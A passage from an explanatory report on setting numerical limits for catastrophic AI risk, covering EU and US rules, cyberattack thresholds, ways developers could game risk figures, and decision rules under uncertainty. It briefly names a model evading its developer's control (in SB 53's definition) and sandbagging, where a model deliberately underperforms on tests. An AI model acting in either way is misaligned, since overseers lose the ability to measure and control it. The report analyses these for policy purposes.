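| B | 11% | $11 million | 3 × 2 = 6 | $1.2 million |

The grid ranks B above A, although A's expected damage is almost seven times as large. Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that they can then be worse than choosing at random. AI risks often follow that pattern, ranging from daily scams to a possible catastrophe. The grid also looks like a rough estimate because it contains no decimals, so fewer people think to check it.

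*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster, argues that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is also a choice. I think that is right, and most of the faults described above support it. A critic can find the independence assumption in a five-step calculation and work out how it affects the answer, but has no equivalent way to correct a risk described only as "significant".

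### Checks for any estimate

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that the five-step attack has a 0.24% chance of succeeding in a given year, and the regulator's limit is 1%. The regulator can find out how far to trust that figure without rebuilding the model.

1. Find the original document. See whether the event, the period and the range are the same there as in the summary.
2. Ask for the range of each input, then multiply all the low values together and all the high ones. If each 30% could be 20% or 40%, the result runs from 0.03% to 1%, and the second digit of "0.24%" means nothing.
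3. Ask which steps depend on the same thing, and count those as one. If three of the five depend on how well the AI writes code, the estimate rises to 2.7%, well above the limit.
4. Ask which routes to the harm are missing and what allowance the developer has made for them. If there is none, the figure cannot show that the total risk is below the limit.
5. Ask how likely the whole argument is to be wrong, and how high the risk would be in that case. A 5% chance of a serious flaw and a 10% risk if there is one add 0.5 percentage points, twice the reported figure.
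6. Identify the input that moves the result most, and find out who chose it and why. Replace it with the value an informed opponent would choose. If the decision changes, that input is the one to investigate.
7. Ask for a prediction that could fail within a year or two, such as the result of a trial or the number of attacks that companies report. If the developer can't offer one, the regulator will have no way to learn whether the estimate was any good.

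## Can a numerical risk limit be written into AI rules?

A regulator who trusts a developer's risk estimate still needs a limit to compare it with. Nuclear and aviation regulators use limits that combine a harm with a frequency, such as one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years. The main AI rules in Europe and the United States contain no such limit. The EU lets each developer choose its own, while California and New York define how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic but set no maximum probability for it.

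### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers can show that they have done so by following the code of practice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary, that providers can comply by other suitable means, and that the European Commission was to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026.

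A developer that signs the code must write scenarios for each systemic risk, model how the harm would come about, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be numerical, such as a range of percentages for a range of damage in euros. It can also be a pair of labels, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word, such as "moderate".

The developer then defines risk tiers and uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the developer may add risk estimates to them. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For example, a developer could treat the risk as unacceptable once a model completes a simulated attack on a company's network in half of its attempts. That success rate is measurable, but it is not an estimate of how much damage such a model would do.

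The developer also has to justify the tiers and leave a safety margin, in case its tests missed something, the model improves after release or attackers get around the safeguards. Under Commitment 4 of the code, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the developer both sets the criteria and decides whether to go ahead.

The code's safety chapter (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) says developers will often need methods that are at least "state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. But Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which risk-modelling methods qualify, so a developer could probably defend either a detailed simulation or a simple grid.

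According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release. The office can therefore question an estimate, but it has no official limit to compare it with.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of the largest AI models. Under the statute (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)), a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must be a risk that the model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

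- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law sometimes get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the floor as "50 or more" people and "at least" $1 billion, whereas the California Assembly's official analysis gives "more than 50", like the statute. The difference matters only for an incident with exactly 50 victims. More seriously, the forum lists the three kinds of conduct next to the casualties, as if any one item were enough. On that reading, a model that might briefly escape its developer's control without harming anyone would pose a catastrophic risk, but under the statute it would not.

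New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, and counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that text (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), so descriptions based on the 2025 bill are out of date. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

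Both laws specify how severe a harm must be, but not how likely. Suppose one model has a 1-in-20 chance each year of contributing to an attack with 60 deaths, and another has a 1-in-20-million chance. Both attacks exceed the threshold of 50. The word "material" presumably excludes the second model, but neither law sets the probability at which a risk becomes material.

The floor also excludes harm spread across many smaller incidents. A thousand AI-aided ransomware attacks that cost $5 million each would do $5 billion in damage, but none would count as a catastrophe, while a single attack that cost $1.1 billion would.

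To turn the definition into a risk limit, a legislature would have to add a probability and a period. The British guideline, for example, sets a limit of one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills at least 50 people. The legislature would also have to say whether the limit applies to each model, each developer or the whole industry. If ten developers each posed a yearly risk of one in 5,000, and the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such incident would be about one in 500.

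New York and California both rely on disclosure instead of a numerical limit. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk (Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*). In California, they must also assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services (CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*).

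### Federal proposals

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) says that under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

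"Imminent" describes when a harm will happen, so it poorly suits a steady statistical risk. Suppose officials believe that a model has a 2% chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills thousands. The chance is 18% over ten years but only about 0.04% in any given week, and a judge might reasonably find that the attack is not imminent. The imminence test would work better when officials have discovered a particular plot or a fault that attackers are about to exploit.

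Under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Internal controls usually specify who must approve a decision and what records the company keeps, so the standards could be strict without setting a limit on risk. Auditors could then confirm that a company had followed its procedures, but not that its models were safe enough.

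### What have companies promised?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

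The raters work for SaferAI, which advocates numerical risk management and developed the approach behind the criteria, so the scores partly measure how closely companies follow SaferAI's advice. The ratings also cover what companies wrote rather than what they do. But readers can easily check the finding about risk tolerance against the frameworks. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't quantify "severe". OpenAI defines severe harm but, like the state laws, gives no probability.

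The software company Magic comes closer to a numerical limit. Its framework, quoted in Jackson and colleagues' study of cyber thresholds, covers models that would make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. It also describes a talented computer science student who, after spending three months and $1 million on computing, has "a substantial chance" of breaking such infrastructure. Magic does not say what probability counts as substantial.

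In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar evidence about their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks but had made different commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published that July, describes a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified the model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, which triggered extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its list of thresholds two months earlier. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but it had no published threshold that required it to.

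### From a risk limit to a test score

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm that people care about, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine release decisions directly. They therefore propose that a company choose a tolerable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the tolerable level, and that risk estimates could be used more directly as they improve.

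Suppose a regulator will accept $1 billion a year in additional damage from cyberattacks. Risk modellers estimate that an AI model scoring 10% on a hacking test would add $0.2 billion, one scoring 20% would add $0.6 billion, and one scoring 30% would add $1.5 billion. The regulator sets the threshold at 20%, and from then on developers only have to run the test. The estimates are still uncertain, but experts debate them once, when the regulator sets the threshold, instead of before every release.

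*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends safety buffers that grow with the measurement error and the seriousness of the risk. In the example above, if the true damage could be twice the estimate, a model scoring 20% might add $1.2 billion, so the regulator would have to lower the threshold to 10%.

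The Oxford group wanted numerical tiers wherever the evidence allows. They thought cybersecurity was suitable because it has incident reports and a measurable baseline, and because minor harms would probably occur before major ones. For damage to fundamental rights or public information, they preferred tiers based on detailed scenarios, with capability tests as a last resort. Setting numerical tiers for every risk would hide the differences in the evidence behind them.

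They also described two ways to enforce a tier. With a risk budget, a developer may choose any combination of safeguards that brings the risk below the limit. The regulator can instead require particular safeguards, whatever they cost. A budget rewards developers for finding cheaper safeguards, but it depends on knowing how much each one reduces the risk. Requiring a specific safeguard makes more sense for measures such as protecting a model from theft, since a thief could remove most of the other safeguards.

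### A cyber limit, step by step

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attempts the full calculation for a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI totaled only $16.6 billion in 2024, but most victims don't report to it.

The next step divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, the authors assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion in losses. They chose the inputs to make the ten kinds add up to $500 billion, so the inputs aren't independent evidence for that total.

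They then estimate how many attacks AI would add and how often those would succeed. For phishing, they assume 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The estimated loss from ransomware against large companies is $12 billion, based on an assumed 5,000 more attempts, a 60% success rate and a loss of $4 million per success. The 60% is Mythos Preview's result on the simulated network. The estimated losses from all ten kinds of attack total $67.9 billion.

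That figure assumes anyone can use the model over the internet. The authors multiply it by an "exposure" for each way of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Exposure compared with public access | Added damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with a downloadable copy | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
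| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | almost 0 | under $0.01 billion |

The last step is to compare the damage, $67.9 billion, with a limit of $1 billion taken from SB 53. The limit is about 1.5% of the damage, so safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access.

The conclusion about public access is fairly robust. Even with the lowest baseline, $100 billion, the added damage would be $13.6 billion, and it would fall below the limit only if the assumed number of extra attacks were nearly 14 times too high. Some assumptions also make the estimate too low. If existing phishers used AI too, and their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

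However, the calculation leaves out all the ways AI helps defenders. The paper shows that if better defences prevented all the added damage from simpler attacks, such as phishing, about $18 billion would remain. Most of that figure depends on the 60% success rate, but a second estimate in the paper, based on SaferAI's ransomware model, is 8.4%. At the lower rate, the remaining damage would be less than $3 billion, still above the limit but much closer to it.

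The figure for vetted customers is much weaker because the exposures in the table are the authors' guesses, so the table can't show that vetting works. But it does give an auditor a specific question to investigate: whether a company's identity checks, monitoring and security really prevent 98.5% of the exposure.

The limit is also open to dispute. SB 53's $1 billion refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The paper acknowledges this and uses $1 billion only as a rough reference. A government could also decide that the model's benefits justify tolerating $10 billion a year in harm, and the calculation would not show that decision to be wrong.

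### The trigger does not follow from the damage

The authors propose a threshold based on a test result. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model can complete the whole simulated attack at least once within a fixed amount of computing and number of attempts. They say this rule would stand even if the damage estimates changed, because no model had completed the attack before 2026 and the first completions mark a real change in ability.

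That makes the rule easier to defend, but the rule is no longer tied to the limit. The paper estimates that public access to a model that never completed the attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in losses, mainly through phishing and other simple fraud. To stay within the $1 billion limit, a regulator would have to act long before a model met the trigger.

The rule's statistical test also needs work. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky result from triggering the rule. With the type of interval used, however, a single success is always enough. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model with a true success rate of 2% would have an 18% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A regulator could solve this by requiring the lower end to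 exceed a higher figure, such as 5%, but would then have to justify that figure.

### Biology and AI research

The authors found the evidence on biological weapons too thin for even a provisional limit. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. AI already does well on tests of knowledge, and leading models score more than twice as high as experts on the virology troubleshooting test. But the main obstacles are physical or depend on practical skill, such as obtaining materials, preparing the agent and spreading it. No validated public test covers all six stages.

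Anthropic has run trials in which AI helped people write laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold increase Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so chance could explain the differences between the models.

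The paper describes a possible future limit that would apply if a simulation based on expert estimates showed AI raising the chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, perhaps two, with most of the increase at the difficult physical stages. But a factor alone doesn't limit the added risk, which also depends on the starting chance. Doubling a yearly chance of one in a million adds one expected attack in a million years, while doubling a yearly chance of one in 100 adds one per century.

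For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper proposes a threshold that a model crosses if progress runs at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview ran at about 2.7 times the trend, measured by a combined index of benchmark scores, so that model did not cross the threshold.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's own threshold is twice the normal rate for a year. Three months at five times the normal rate produces 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at twice the normal rate produces 24 months' worth, so each yields 12 extra months. But a company that ran at four times the normal rate for a year would gain 36 extra months without crossing the proposed limit. A regulator could avoid this by limiting the total gain over any twelve months instead of the rate.

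### Who sets the limit, and who calculates?

Caputo and colleagues argue that governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, after public debate, because the public bears the risk and companies are under pressure to release quickly. They suggest surveying the people affected or studying what risks society already accepts. People accept very different risks from cars and from nuclear reactors, so neither method would settle the question, but both would be more legitimate than leaving the choice to the developer.

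Current laws give developers little reason to set a numerical risk limit. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company can break a promise to keep added damage below $1 billion a year, but it can hardly break a promise to keep risk "acceptable." The fine is also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which the full set of duties applies, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. A common limit would remove the advantage of being vague only if the law required every large developer to report against it.

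At the workshop on AI risk modelling, some participants thought developers should produce at least the basic risk model, since they know their systems best. Outside evaluators would then check and challenge it and add their own information. Governments would also have to contribute, because a company cannot easily find out how many criminal groups or terrorists would use its model.

Jackson and colleagues report that participants agreed an organisation should not advise a developer and later audit the same risk model. The researchers suggest assigning evaluators at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one, although a small field may have too few qualified evaluators for this to work. Participants mentioned insurers and product-testing laboratories as possible examples to follow. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according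 to the California Assembly, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law.

Some participants also liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would compare risk models from several independent teams. They warned that governments have pressured the climate panel to be conservative, and that AI companies and their home countries would have similar motives. An auditor can check whether one company followed the rules, but only a body that sees every company's estimates can add up the total risk.

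### How a developer could game the figure

Suppose a limit allows a model to give dangerous help in no more than 0.05% of expert attempts to obtain it. Testers make 10,000 attempts and three succeed, a rate of 0.03%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.09%, so the model passes if the rule uses the central estimate and fails if it uses the upper end. The rule has to specify which figure counts, or it leaves room for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe. One advantage of using the upper end is that a developer can improve its result by testing more.

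Test conditions matter just as much. On the simulated network, models got up to 59% further when testers let them use 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) instead of 10 million, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A developer that tested at the lower limit could report that a model failed where a determined attacker using more tokens would succeed. Repeating the test would not correct for this, or for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

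Several companies compare their model's risk with that of models competitors have already released. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the risk by 20% over the previous one. Each company can truthfully say that it added only 20%, but together they have raised the risk to about 2.5 times its original level. To prevent this, a regulator would have to measure every model against the same baseline, such as the risk before the first release.

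A limit on each model has a similar weakness, because a company could release ten models that each add $0.9 billion in damage and stay below a $1 billion limit every time. A limit on each company would close that gap, but the regulator would then have to decide how to divide the total among established companies and newcomers.

### Disclosure without a manual for attackers

A detailed risk model can help attackers, because it shows which steps of an attack are hardest and which defences matter most. Workshop participants therefore favoured tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the main conclusions and trusted technical bodies would also see the detailed scenarios and figures. Participants thought sharing a model's structure would often be more useful than sharing its exact inputs, which are more sensitive and apply to fewer situations.

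Secrecy can make faults in a risk model harder to find. Public criticism exposed many of the faults in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. If only a few approved reviewers can see the inputs to an AI risk model, they may share the modellers' assumptions and miss the same errors. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the reviewers' objections and keeping secret only the figures that would help an attacker.

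Developers also have a legal reason to keep quiet about risk. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. One calculates a 2% yearly chance of a disaster and records it, while the other never does the calculation. If the disaster happens, the first company's document is evidence that it could foresee the harm. Participants proposed safe harbours, meaning legal protection for a developer, evaluator or government body that discloses a risk in good faith before anyone has a remedy. This protection would have to be narrow, because although it could prevent a court from penalising the disclosure, it shouldn't excuse a company that reports a danger and then does nothing.

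Participants also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and others report problems. NASA runs it because people in aviation were reluctant to report them directly to their regulator. A similar neutral body could collect the incident reports that AI risk models lack.

### When the number changes with every model

In February 2026 Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed none of its ten attempts at the simulated network attack. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed six. The EU code requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to report on each new model. Annual reviews alone would be far too slow. Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing a model before training, at several points during training and again before release. The first assessment would be a forecast based on the planned data and computing power, so a developer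 could prepare safeguards before it needed them.

The risk from a model can also rise after release, when someone finds a new way around its safeguards or connects it to better tools. A limit that applies only on the day of release would not cover this increase. But if the limit applies continuously, a model that was legal at release could later become illegal without any change by its developer, and businesses may already depend on it. The law would need a rule for such cases, such as giving the developer 30 days to add safeguards unless the danger is immediate.

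Estimates also change because modellers improve their methods. Suppose the limit is $1 billion, and the estimated risk was $0.8 billion for last year's model and is $1.2 billion for this year's. If the new method would have put last year's model at $1.1 billion, most of the increase comes from the method, and last year's model was over the limit too. Regulators should require developers to recalculate the previous model's risk whenever the method changes. The law could fix the tolerable level of harm and the procedure for calculating harm, and leave the test scores to technical rules that officials can update within weeks.

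## How can a regulator decide when estimates differ a hundredfold?

When experts' estimates differ widely, averaging them doesn't resolve the disagreement, and the choice of average can decide whether the risk exceeds a regulator's limit. Suppose the limit for some disaster is a 5% chance over ten years, and two equally trusted experts put the chance at 0.1% and 25%. The ordinary, or arithmetic, average of their estimates is about 12.6%, well above the limit. The geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.6%, well below it.

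### Which average?

The arithmetic average makes sense if one expert is right and nobody knows which. If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 0.1% or 25%, the disaster would happen in 12.55% of cases. The average is also the right figure to multiply by the damage to get the expected damage, which rises in proportion to the probability.

Even then, the official should work out the result under each estimate first and average only at the end. If the two figures are yearly risks and the official wants the chance of getting through 20 years without a disaster, compounding the 12.55% average gives 7%. But the chance is 98% if the first expert is right and 0.3% if the second is, which averages to 49%.

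The main argument for the geometric average is that very low estimates barely affect the arithmetic average. If the first expert finds new evidence and lowers their estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the arithmetic average moves only from 12.55% to 12.5%, while the geometric average falls a thousandfold. This sensitivity is an advantage if the expert has excellent evidence, but a serious fault if the expert is merely overconfident.

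Forecasters who prefer the geometric method usually apply it to odds, which gives 1.8% for the two experts. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, objects that the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. One reader replied that forecasters could scale the figures up to 100%. The author answered that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

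Other readers reported that averaging odds or taking the median had been more accurate on forecasting questions with known answers. One gave an example where the arithmetic average fails badly. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning, and the tenth person says one in ten. The arithmetic average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying.

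So the regulator has to find out why the estimates differ. If the experts hold rival theories that could each be right, the arithmetic average is the better guide to spending. If one expert has made an obvious mistake, the regulator should leave that estimate out, because averaging won't correct it.

Means and medians can differ just as much when an estimate has several steps. Suppose an optimist gives each of four steps towards a catastrophe a 20% chance, and a pessimist gives each step 90%. Multiplying the steps gives 0.16% for the optimist and 66% for the pessimist, an average of 33%. An analyst could instead pick one of the two answers at random for each step, multiply the four, and repeat this thousands of times. The median result would be 3.2% and the mean 9.2%.

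An official can use the median to judge whether the world is more likely to be safe or dangerous, but not to decide how much to spend on a safeguard, because the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst combinations are. Analysts who favour it point out that about two-thirds of the random combinations give a risk of 3.2% or less, and conclude that the world is probably fairly safe. That conclusion holds only if people's errors at different steps are unrelated, and a pessimist who is right about the first step is probably right about the others too.

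### The probability at which a measure pays for itself

Officials can sometimes avoid choosing an average at all. Suppose a measure costs $2 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. It breaks even when half the expected loss equals the cost:

½ × p × $1 trillion = $2 billion, so p = 0.4% a year

The official needs to know only whether the yearly risk is above or below 0.4%.

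The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of analysis when officials know the range of outcomes but cannot say which are more likely. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it. By the same reasoning, if a use of AI would cause $500 million in harm and bring at least $600 million in benefits, banning it would be a mistake.

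A 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the remaining years, is about 0.4% a year, roughly the same as the break-even figure. That figure depends on how well the measure works, which may be as uncertain as the risk. If the measure removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, it would break even at 2%.

### One choice under several rules

Break-even analysis doesn't settle whether to adopt the measure when credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose they run from 0.01% to 5% a year. At 0.01%, the measure prevents $50 million in expected losses a year, for a net loss of $1.95 billion. At 5%, it prevents $25 billion, for a net gain of $23 billion.

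To calculate an expected value, the official has to give each estimate a weight. One way is to treat every tenfold step in the range as equally likely, so that the true risk is as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%. The median is then 0.22%, and there is a 59% chance that the risk is below the break-even point. But the high values pull the average up to 0.8%, so the measure prevents expected losses of $4 billion a year at a cost of $2 billion. It is worth the money even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

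Another rule, which needs no weights, is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret. Regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision the official could have made knowing the true risk. If the government adopts the measure, its greatest regret is the $1.95 billion it wastes when the risk is 0.01%. If it does nothing, its greatest regret is the $23 billion it forgoes when the risk is 5%. Under this rule, the government therefore adopts the measure. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses the same rule to compare climate policies, because there is no strong consensus on how likely each competing economic model is to be right.

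Under the worst-case rule, or maximin, the official chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. If the risk is 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion a year from doing nothing and $27 billion from adopting the measure, including its cost, so the government again adopts it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes this rule as often too conservative.

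All three rules favour the measure when the official includes estimates as high as 5%, but they give different answers when the range is narrower. The lowest estimate in the table is always 0.01%, and the expected value again gives equal weight to each tenfold step.

| Highest estimate admitted | Expected value | Least maximum regret | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Reject | Reject | Reject |
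| 0.7% | Reject | Reject | Adopt |
| 2% | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| 5% | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

Whose estimates the official takes seriously therefore matters at least as much as the choice of rule. One more forecaster who says 5% can reverse the result. A forecaster who says one in a million has almost no effect on the regret rule, because the government can waste at most the $2 billion it spends. Anyone who wants the measure adopted has a reason to bring in one alarming estimate, so the regulator should set the criteria for accepting estimates before seeing them.

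Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option can change its choice between the existing ones, even when the new option is not selected. In the 0.7% row, the rule rejects the measure. If someone then proposes a second measure that costs $3 billion a year and removes the whole risk, the maximum regret becomes $4 billion for doing nothing, $2.9 billion for the new measure and $2.5 billion for the original measure. The rule now selects the original measure, although the risk estimates have not changed.

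What the worst-case rule (maximin) recommends depends on what counts as a result. The calculation above compared expected losses at the highest probability. If an official instead compares the losses when the disaster happens, the worst result is $1 trillion without the measure and $1.002 trillion with it, because the measure adds its own cost and can't rule the disaster out. The official would then reject every safeguard that only makes the disaster less likely, but would pay almost $1 trillion for one that eliminates the risk.

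Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, prefers a compromise that weights the best and worst cases. An official decides which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider, and how pessimistic to be in weighting them. Farber likes this method because the arithmetic is simple and because elected or appointed officials make the value judgement openly, instead of leaving it hidden in a technical model. In the example, the measure is worth adopting if the 5% estimate gets a weight of at least 8%, so an official who rejects it would have to say openly that the estimate deserves less weight than that.

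### Looking for a plan that works in many futures

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI regulators face "deep uncertainty", because neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or what harm they will cause. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for such situations, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) present it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* as an alternative to planning for a single best-estimate future.

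Analysts run a computer model of a proposed policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then search the results for the conditions under which the policy fails. For the $2 billion measure, they might vary the risk, the size of the loss and the share of the risk that the measure removes, and find that it fails mainly when the risk is below 0.1% or attackers quickly find a way around it. They then redesign the policy to deal with those failures and test it again. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes this as stress-testing a strategy, using computation to make better decisions rather than better predictions.

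The redesigned policy often includes a plan to learn more about the risk. Suppose the measure would run for ten years, and a $1 billion study could show after one year whether the yearly risk is 0.01% or 5%. The table gives the regret for four strategies over the ten years, ignoring interest.

| Strategy | Regret if the risk is 0.01% | Regret if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the measure | None | $230 billion |
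| Adopt it for ten years | $19.5 billion | None |
| Study first, then adopt it if the risk is high | $1 billion | $24 billion |
| Adopt it now, and repeal it if the study finds a low risk | $3 billion | $1 billion |

In hindsight, another strategy always does better than the last one, but never by much. The last strategy depends on the government being able to repeal the rule, which is harder once companies have reorganised around it or an agency exists to enforce it. Also, no study could measure the risk of an AI catastrophe within a year. A more realistic plan would specify in advance which results would count as evidence, such as how much AI helps novices in a laboratory trial, and how the rule would change in response.

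Sunstein notes that US guidance from 2003 told agencies to consider deferring a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay can be expensive. An agency that lacks the information to decide usually also lacks the information to calculate the cost of delay. In the table, studying first costs $23 billion more than acting at once if the risk is high, and saves only $2 billion if it is low.

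Analysts using robust decision making must still judge which assumptions are plausible and how bad a result must be to count as a failure. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) proposes that experts, officials and the public make these judgments together. That would make the choices more legitimate, but people could still disagree about whether to include a 5% risk in the analysis.

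### When should officials plan for the worst?

In his essay, Sunstein considers whether governments should follow the worst-case rule when they can't assign probabilities at all. Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule's appeal with a choice between two options. In the first, you either get $100 or get shot, and in the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second if they had no idea how likely the shooting was.

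Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner sets three conditions for using the rule. The decision-maker must lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains that caution gives up, and find the worst outcome of the riskier option hardly acceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Critics object that these conditions make the rule trivial, since anyone would accept a tiny loss to avoid a possible catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that this is a problem, because the policies people argue about nearly always involve large losses. He writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Economists also object that only someone infinitely risk-averse would follow the rule. Sunstein rejects that objection for cases where nobody can assign probabilities, but accepts a version of it where officials know the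 probability is small. If they know it lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, a strict worst-case rule would still require them to eliminate the danger, no matter how much they had to give up.

Sunstein thinks regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities and can usually name a range. Even when they can't, they can ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, would ban it, which is absurd if the country can easily absorb the loss. But a modest cost is worth paying to avoid a possible loss of millions of lives.

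By this test, the worst-case rule can support some AI restrictions but not others. Jackson and colleagues point to the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which treat certain dangers as intolerable instead of trying to manage them. A ban on AI systems built to design such weapons comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions because it would give up little of value, whereas a ban on all advanced AI does not because it could give up enormous gains.

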